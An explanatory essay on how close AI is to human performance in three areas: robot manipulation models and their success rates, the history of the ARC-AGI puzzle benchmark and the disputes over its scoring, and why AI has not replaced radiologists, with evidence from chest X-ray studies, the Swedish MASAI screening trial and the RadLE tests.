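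Demonstrators do the same task in different ways, which is a problem for a network that copies them. Suppose half of them reach around a glass on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the glass. Flow matching, the usual solution, starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in several small steps:

new commands = old commands + 0.2 × v

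Here v is a correction that the network computes from the images, the instruction and the current version of the commands. After five steps, the random numbers have become one coherent movement, either left or right.

Researchers put these parts together over about two years. RT-1, which Google presented in December 2022, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots. In 2023, Google's RT-2 started from a network trained on web data and output movements as text. Later that year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence released its first model, π0, in October 2024. It combined web training, data from many robots and flow matching.

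### Practice after imitation

A model that only copies people can be at best about as good as its demonstrations, and teleoperated demonstrations tend to be slow. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, therefore had Physical Intelligence's robots practise. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. From these attempts, a second network learns to predict how many time steps remain until the task is done. The researchers use its predictions to score each action:

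advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps used

If the network predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900, the advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, which means the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had instead dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 1,100, the advantage would be −150.

The researchers label actions that score above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative", but they label human corrections positive regardless of score. The main model trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input, and after training the researchers always ask it for positive actions. This lets them use bad attempts as training data.

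In the tests, the robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it, and 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine. It had 500 seconds for a button-up shirt and 600 seconds to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. Success rates were at least 90% for everything except the button-up shirt. For the button-up shirt and the espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. Most box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

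Practice can also remove a specific fault. The robot often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

For plain garments, these results are not much better than those of SpeedFolding, which in 2022 folded 93% in under two minutes on average. The bigger advance is in breadth, because the same method also taught robots to make coffee and assemble boxes, and nobody had to specify where the folds should go.

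### What the companies measured

π∗0.6 needed a separately tuned version for each task. π0.7, from April 2026, matched those versions with a single model. Ai and colleagues then tried it on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no recordings of laundry folding at all. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

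The model adapted what it had learned on the smaller robots. People operating those robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. But it only matched the ten people when they were working through an unfamiliar and rather clumsy machine, and they would surely have done much better with their own hands.

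π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. It's hard to be sure what counts as new, though. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not deliberately recorded. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and the company could then train a network to give the same instructions automatically. A long search of the training data turned up two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, and some related outside data.

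Generalist, another American robotics company, has reported the highest success rates. Its first large model reached 99% in some cases in November 2025, according to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, but the best versions had more than 550 hours of data for those tasks. For GEN-1, from April 2026, Generalist used about one hour of robot data per task. The last column below is for a network that learned each task from scratch.

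| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding a box | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing a phone | 99% | 62% | 42% |

GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. The timing covers only the folding, not fetching the cardboard or putting the box away.

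Generalist has also published videos of long runs without human intervention, covering 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 packed blocks. These videos are weaker evidence than success rates, because viewers don't know how many runs the company filmed. If each box had a 99% chance of success, a robot would get through 200 in a row only about 13% of the time. Either GEN-1 is more than 99% reliable at this task, or Generalist picked a good run. The 1,800 blocks are harder to explain by luck, since a robot with a 99% success rate per block would practically never pack that many in a row. But the runs may still include mistakes that the robot corrected. Generalist admits that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried.

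GEN-1.5, from August 2026, trades reliability for quick learning. After a person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, the model attempts it without further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Brief training on five minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. One model that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush used a banana when no brush was available.

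The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi tested its robots on four household jobs: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa (*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026). The training data included these jobs, but not the rooms or the particular objects used in the tests. A five-billion-parameter version of the model succeeded 75% of the time, and a ten-billion-parameter version succeeded 79% of the time.

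The company also trained the smaller version on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, using an average of less than ten hours of data per task. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model trained on the same data. Each task had only ten trials, so the totals were 30 and 16 successes out of 40. This is enough to show that Xiaomi's model was better on these tasks, but its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Xiaomi itself chose the tasks and tuned π0.5.

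Humanoid robots with jointed fingers do worse. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's figures for a model released in July 2026 controlling a five-fingered hand. The hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, probably because that requires lining up the thread. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. *IronMind* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPENG, reports a 55% success rate for a humanoid on six difficult tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions.

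On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a successor that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA. In the company's tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task. Some tasks improved much more. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug. For sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, it rose from 0% to 52%, so the new model still failed almost half the time.

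In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. A 96% success rate over 25 attempts would be much weaker evidence of reliability than the same rate over 10,000.

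### Robots with paying customers

Commercial work is a better test of robots than tasks a developer has picked for a demonstration. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its π0.6 model commercially. Weave's robots fold customers' laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck or does a poor job.

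Ultra's robot worked without help for 96.4% of a full shift. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Weave's robot ran by itself 92% of the time. Over eight hours, Ultra's robot would need about 17 minutes of help and Weave's about 38. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in its model's early training, interventions per load fell by half.

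These rates may be good enough for a business. If a robot needs a person 3.6% of the time, one person could in theory look after 27 robots. The real number would be lower, because several robots will sometimes need help at once.

The rates are weaker evidence of what the robots can do alone. The percentages measure time rather than tasks, and a person might rescue many orders in a few minutes. Ultra's figure also comes from a single filmed shift, and both companies have an interest in making their robots look good. Still, their customers pay for the results, which is better evidence that the robots can do useful work than a laboratory video would be.

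RoboHorizon also reports that Ultra's robot packed 165 items an hour. The earlier figure of 400 to 600 items an hour for people is for picking, which is simpler than packing, so comparing the figures doesn't show how much slower the robot is.

### Tests by outsiders

Results from independent tests are much weaker, although most of these tests take place in simulation. *XPolicyLab* (2026), from a group led by laboratories at the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, collects results from two public leaderboards. One is RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In tidy, predictable scenes, the leading model in August 2026 succeeded 77.8% of the time. When the software randomised the scenes, its success rate fell to 1.9%. The rate for π0.5 fell much less, from 70.7% to 46.0%.

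The leading model's score fell from 77.8% to 1.9%, which means it had learned the test scenes rather than the tasks. Tests in tidy scenes alone would have made it look like the better model.

RoboDojo, the other leaderboard, has 42 simulated tasks that test precision, memory, long sequences and open-ended instructions, among other things. The best model completed 14.9% of attempts. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came second with 13.9%, although it scored 75% on real household jobs. The gap between its two scores shows how much a success rate depends on who chooses the tasks. It is not evidence that Xiaomi exaggerated, because the RoboDojo tasks are different and deliberately hard, and a model that learned mostly from real cameras may be at a disadvantage in a simulator.

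RoboArena and RoboChallenge test models on real robots, which avoids the problem of simulation. In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities run two models on a task of their choice without knowing which is which, then pick the better one. This makes it hard for a company to tune its model to the test. But RoboArena only ranks models against each other, so it can't show how far the best one is from human skill.

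Outsiders may soon be able to test the strongest models more easily. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting selected users adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots.

### How close are robots to people?

On repeated factory tasks, robots' success rate is close to an ordinary worker's, but they are probably still slower. The best evidence is GEN-1's 99% success rate on boxes and phones, which took an hour of robot data per task, an amount a factory could collect. The Mercedes trial is closer to real production, but its success rate was lower, at 96%. If that figure applies to single brackets and a car needs ten of them, the robot would get the whole set right only about two thirds of the time. Many production lines need far more than 99%, because a missing part can stop everything downstream. I therefore think the stall is ending for repeated factory tasks, but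 only where a robot can retry or a person can fix the occasional mistake.

Unfamiliar homes are much harder for robots. An ordinary adult can do nearly everything that π0.7 and Xiaomi's robots attempt in a stranger's kitchen, while the robots succeed 60% to 80% of the time. At 80% per job, a robot would finish ten jobs in a row without a failure only 11% of the time. The time limits are also generous, since most people need far less than 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt. The stall continues, although robots have improved quickly from two years earlier, when almost none could do useful work in a new home.

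The range of tasks is also still narrow. Google's 200 tasks are a lot for a robot, but a person does many more without special training and can usually work out a new one from a brief explanation. GEN-1.5 has begun to learn this way, though so far only tasks that take a few seconds.

No robot is close to matching a skilled craftsperson. A robot hand that fails to screw in a light bulb 64% of the time could not do an electrician's job, and none of these tests includes anything like wiring a house or sewing a jacket. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that it was still working on the precision and speed needed for human-level dexterity. Brooks's argument about touch remains strongest for skilled manual work, because the tasks robots have mastered are mostly ones in which a camera can show whether the grip is right.

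## Why did simple visual puzzles defeat AI from 2019 to 2024?

Each puzzle required figuring out an unfamiliar rule, but the language models of the time mostly answered immediately, using patterns they had already learned. Scores rose quickly once researchers got programs to work through each puzzle before answering. Training on similar puzzles probably explains some of the later gains.

### What the puzzles test

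François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. A chess program plays well because its developers gave it chess knowledge or millions of practice games, and it may be useless at everything else. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

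A fair test of this has to limit how much prior knowledge helps, so ARC-AGI relies only on core knowledge, the basic assumptions that some psychologists think people are born with. For example, people expect objects to hold together and to affect each other by touching. They can compare small numbers, and they notice symmetry and whether one thing is inside another. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

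Each puzzle has about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids showing "before" and "after". The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid exactly, including its size and the colour of every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

In one of Chollet's puzzles, each "before" grid has a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the "after" grid, the blue shape is in the same place and the red one is touching it. Most people infer that the red shape slid until it hit the blue one. The solution is to slide the red shape in the new grid until it touches the blue one. A rule such as "move red three cells to the right" might fit one example, but it fails when the gap is wider.

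Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and kept 200 of them hidden, so memorising the public ones was little use. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test, but warned that it might have shortcuts nobody had foreseen.

### How well do people do?

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online. Most got five puzzles, with three attempts at each. On average, they solved 76.2% of puzzles from the training set and 64.2% from the harder public evaluation set. On the evaluation set, a third of people solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none. About a quarter quit early, so the true average could be between 55.9% and 68.9%. The pay was mostly a flat $10, and a stronger incentive might have raised scores.

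ARC Prize set 85% as the score needed to win its grand prize. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it promised to keep running the contest until an efficient open-source program reached that score. People often quote 85% as the human level, but an average person would have scored well below it. The confusion is understandable because an earlier study had put human accuracy at 83.8%, though it used only 40 puzzles from the training set.

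Only about ten people tried each puzzle, but at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases. A program that scores 70% beats the average person, but a small group of people who pooled their answers would still do much better.

### From 20% to 87.5%

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of the contests. In 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Two further contests, in 2022 and 2023, offered $100,000 each, but by early 2024 the best score was still about a third. In the 2024 contest, 1,430 teams competed for more than $1 million, and the best entry scored 53.5%.

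Language models got much better at other tasks over the same period, but barely improved on ARC-AGI. Chollet said their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024.

| Date | System | Score on version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o answering directly | 5% |
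| 2024 | GPT-4o writing thousands of programs per puzzle | 42% |
| 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3, within a $10,000 computing limit | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3 with 172 times as much computing | 87.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But o3 clearly scored above the average person, who solves 60.2% of the public evaluation puzzles in the two attempts ARC Prize now allows.

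o3 had far more computing power than the contest entries. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, those run on a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. It had also trained on many of the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that its training included 75% of the version 1 dataset. Chollet had published the training puzzles partly for this purpose, and ARC Prize tested o3 on puzzles that were not public, so the result stands. But it is not the score of a system meeting this kind of puzzle for the first time.

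### The methods that worked

Chollet expected the solution to come from program search, and the 2020 winner used it. Programmers write a library of simple operations, such as "find the red shape" or "slide until contact". The computer then tries combinations of operations until one turns every "before" grid in the examples into its "after" grid, and runs that program on the new grid. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the program. With 100 operations, there are a million possible three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. The method also fails if a puzzle needs an operation missing from the library.

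A language model can make the search much more efficient by proposing plausible programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle, checked them against the examples, and took a vote among the best. This method got GPT-4o to 42%.

The 2024 contest winner used test-time training. A network's adjustable numbers are normally fixed before use, but in test-time training the system adjusts them again for each puzzle, using that puzzle's examples. Three examples are too few to train on, so engineers make more by rotating and mirroring the grids and swapping their colours. If red slides into blue in the original, a rotated and recoloured copy might show green sliding upwards into yellow, which follows the same rule.

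o3 took a third approach, which was to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it, rewarding chains that ended in correct answers. A model trained like this can propose a rule, notice that it fails on the second example and try another. It does roughly what program search does, but in words and without a fixed library of operations.

All these methods do new work on each puzzle. A language model that answers directly has no opportunity to test its first idea.

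### Harder versions

ARC Prize released version 2 in March 2025. It has the same kind of grids, but the rules take several steps or interact. By ARC Prize's figures, people need about ten times as long per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams that year scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. The winners, from Nvidia, combined test-time training with many computer-generated practice puzzles.

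Four teams passed 85% in 2026, according to Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline, so the improvement was not limited to the largest companies. Commercial models score slightly higher, and ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on version 2 in November.

Version 3, the set of small games without instructions, followed in March 2026. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

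level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 became the first model to score 100%.

A score of 100% on version 3 is well above average human performance. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, and it compares models only with the people who completed each level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because players get no points for unfinished levels and squaring increases the penalty for wasted moves.

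ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, which will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

### The dispute over harnesses

Scores on version 3 depend heavily on the harness because a game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness determines what information the model retains between them. The harness matters much less in versions 1 and 2, where the model sees the whole puzzle at once.

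ARC Prize originally used a simple harness (the software around a model), with a short prompt and no tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built the harness, and it had evidence that custom harnesses can produce misleading scores. One harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

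In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the plain harness because it deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh every time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

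ARC Prize now publishes results both for its standard harness, where the model has only its own notes, and for the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, perhaps because it takes better notes.

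ARC Prize is right to discount harnesses that contain strategies for these particular games. Zeng and colleagues got 95% from GPT-5.6 Sol partly by having it write each game's rules as a program. Preserving a model's reasoning is different because it gives the model no information about the games and helps with any long task. It can also be cheaper. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the standard harness, because the model did not have to keep repeating work.

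The distinction may not last. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### Do right answers come from the right rules?

A solver can find the correct grid using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked models for both the answer and the rule, and judged each rule by hand.

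In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote that rule, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an equivalent one. The researchers had to represent colours as arbitrary numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples only because of how the colours were numbered, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

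With text input and programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the human average of 73%. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Excluding those rules raises the human share to about 9%. People would be level with o3 only if nearly all of the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, which seems unlikely.

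It is less clear that the difference shows weaker reasoning. People saw coloured pictures, but the models got tables of digits, where it is sensible to notice that "colour 3 comes before colour 6". Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts if they were given digits, but nobody has tested this. An unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake, but it is less likely to work on a slightly different puzzle, which matters if ARC-AGI is supposed to measure general ability.

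The models in the study are also old. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes testing newer ones more directly by checking whether they can apply an inferred rule to closely related puzzles.

### Why did it take five years?

Trouble processing images probably doesn't explain the stall, because nearly all the systems received each grid as rows of digits. The version of o3 that ended the stall could not take images at all. When Beger and colleagues gave the released o3 pictures instead of digits, its score without programming tools fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. Text has its own drawbacks, since a vertical line in a 30-column grid becomes a series of digits 30 places apart, but o3 overcame them while still receiving the grids as text.

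Lack of attention explains more of the stall. A $20,000 prize is tiny by the standards of AI research, and the record rose by about 20 percentage points in the year the prize money passed $1 million. In 2026 the two contests drew 8,466 teams, and the version 2 record nearly quadrupled. But better language models were arriving at the same time, and some of the winning methods depended on them. The 2020 contest had also attracted 913 teams, so the puzzles were not being ignored. More money would probably have shortened the stall by a year or two, but I doubt it would have prevented it.

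Limits on computing power mattered less. Giving o3 172 times as much computing power only cut its failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, and later researchers did well with very little. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, more than twice the 2020 winner's score on the hidden puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search with no neural network that scored 13.33% on version 2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each, a respectable result by the standards of 2025. These researchers had hindsight and faster hardware than was available in 2020, but a 44% system would have been affordable years earlier if anyone had known how to build it.

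The best explanation is that AI systems lacked a good way to adapt to each new puzzle. ARC Prize argues that language models without extra reasoning can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. Four years of larger models and more data raised their scores by five percentage points, while o3's reasoning added about 70 within months. In March 2026, ARC Prize found that the newest models still did badly without such reasoning.

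Models like GPT-4o had part of the ability needed to solve these puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly and 42% when Greenblatt's software let it make thousands of guesses and checked them. It could suggest the right rule for many puzzles but couldn't reliably identify which of its suggestions was right. o3 learned to do much of that checking itself.

Practice helps explain why later scores are so high. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize believes this has happened with versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC-AGI's standard colours, although it had not been told the colours or the name of the test. Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but the score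 of a model that has seen millions of similar puzzles partly reflects skill that developers can produce with enough training data.

ARC Prize designed version 3 to make practice less useful, with hidden games that differ from the public ones. Models' scores still rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months. Practice could have helped, since developers may have trained models on games of their own. But every hidden game has its own rules, which a model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing this by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and using them to plan its moves.

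## Why has AI not replaced radiologists?

AI can do only part of a radiologist's work, and law and payment rules require a doctor even for some of the parts it does well. Yet at a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he allowed that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists, so people should stop training new ones.

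### The prediction and the advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn to recognise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and on the demand for scans, and he had no special knowledge of either.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his 2016 statement had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to interpret most images together.

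The ten years ended in autumn 2026. Even when applied only to reading images, the prediction was right only for some narrow tasks, such as sorting mammograms by risk. On hard cases from many kinds of scan, the best general models are nearly as accurate as radiologists but much worse at identifying when they might be wrong.

The advice was bad. Radiology training takes five or six years in the United States, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished by about 2022 and entered the profession during a severe shortage of radiologists. The resident physician who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

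### Early success on chest X-rays

Early results seemed to support the prediction. In *CheXNet* (2017), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford trained a neural network on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and compared it with four radiologists at spotting pneumonia in 420 others. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a reader misses cases or raises false alarms. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

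The comparison was less impressive than it sounded. The researchers had no independent confirmation of which patients had pneumonia, so they scored each reader by agreement with the other radiologists. The radiologists also worked without the patients' histories or earlier X-rays, which they would normally have.

A more serious problem was that networks could be less accurate on scans from hospitals they hadn't been trained on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, then tested it on new X-rays from those two and from a third. They measured AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.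 The network's AUC was 0.931 on X-rays from the first two systems but 0.815 on those from the third.

This was partly because the network could use clues that had nothing to do with lungs. About 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. A network could therefore guess well without finding any disease if it recognised the hospital, for instance from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time.

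Developers now test their tools on data from outside hospitals much more often. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 for detecting prostate cancer in one such test, part of an international study. That is encouraging, but hospitals replace their scanners and change their settings, so a tool that works at one hospital still needs checking at the next.

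### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can take over some of radiologists' reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Half the women in the trial had this double reading. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

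Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They were mainly interested in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours should lead to more interval cancers. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

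| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result does not show whether AI reduced them.

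AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, in which radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. But the figures in the table imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early was useful. Others might never have done any harm, and treating those women would have been a mistake. Only longer follow-up can show how many of each there were.

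In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second reader but provides little evidence about replacing both. AI would also save much less work in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### General models on hard cases

Mammography is a favourable case for AI because the images are standardised and the question is always the same. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta et al., 2025) tested AI where both vary, using 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could work out from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose AI models each gave one diagnosis per case, and partly correct answers earned half marks.

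The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. The researchers picked cases that separate experts from beginners, so these scores don't show how often GPT-5 would misread ordinary scans.

Three months later, an update from the same researchers, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's model had reached 57%. The claim in the title may not hold. The original paper gives the trainees' overall score as 45%, but their scores by imaging type (57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays) average to about 56% over the 50 cases. If 56% is right, Gemini had only about matched the trainees.

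The same laboratory's second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and lets the reader answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

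The scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 60% right earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a score of 400. If it had declined to answer half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same medical knowledge. This scoring is reasonable for a tool that works under a doctor, since a doctor can take over a case the tool declines but may not notice a confident error. The models in this test already have successors, so the gap may have narrowed further.

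Models trained for medicine did worse than the big general ones on this test. The Australian company Harrison.ai reports the opposite for its model, which drafts radiology reports. According to Axis Imaging News, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 86.5 on part of the exam that qualifies British radiologists, where the pass mark averages 73.2, and none of the other models the company tested passed. But Harrison.ai ran the comparison itself, and the general models it names, Opus and GPT-5, belong to families that have since improved a lot. On an older version of the exam, its model passed only 24.3% of the full papers.

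A correct answer doesn't always mean that a model has used the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares two smaller models with three human readers on 80 chest X-ray questions. The readers got 59%, 74% and 81% right. Google's Gemma-4-26B got 69% of the questions it was scored on right, better than the weakest reader, but such models may sometimes rely on clues in the question or on knowing which findings are common, instead of on the image.

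### What narrow tools miss

Most tools that hospitals use are much narrower than these models. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Most check for one finding in one type of image. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of these tools to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

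Running every tool on every scan would produce too many false alarms. If 50 tools each wrongly flag 2% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, only 36% (0.98⁵⁰) of healthy patients get no alarm. A doctor would still need to look at the scans of the other 64%.

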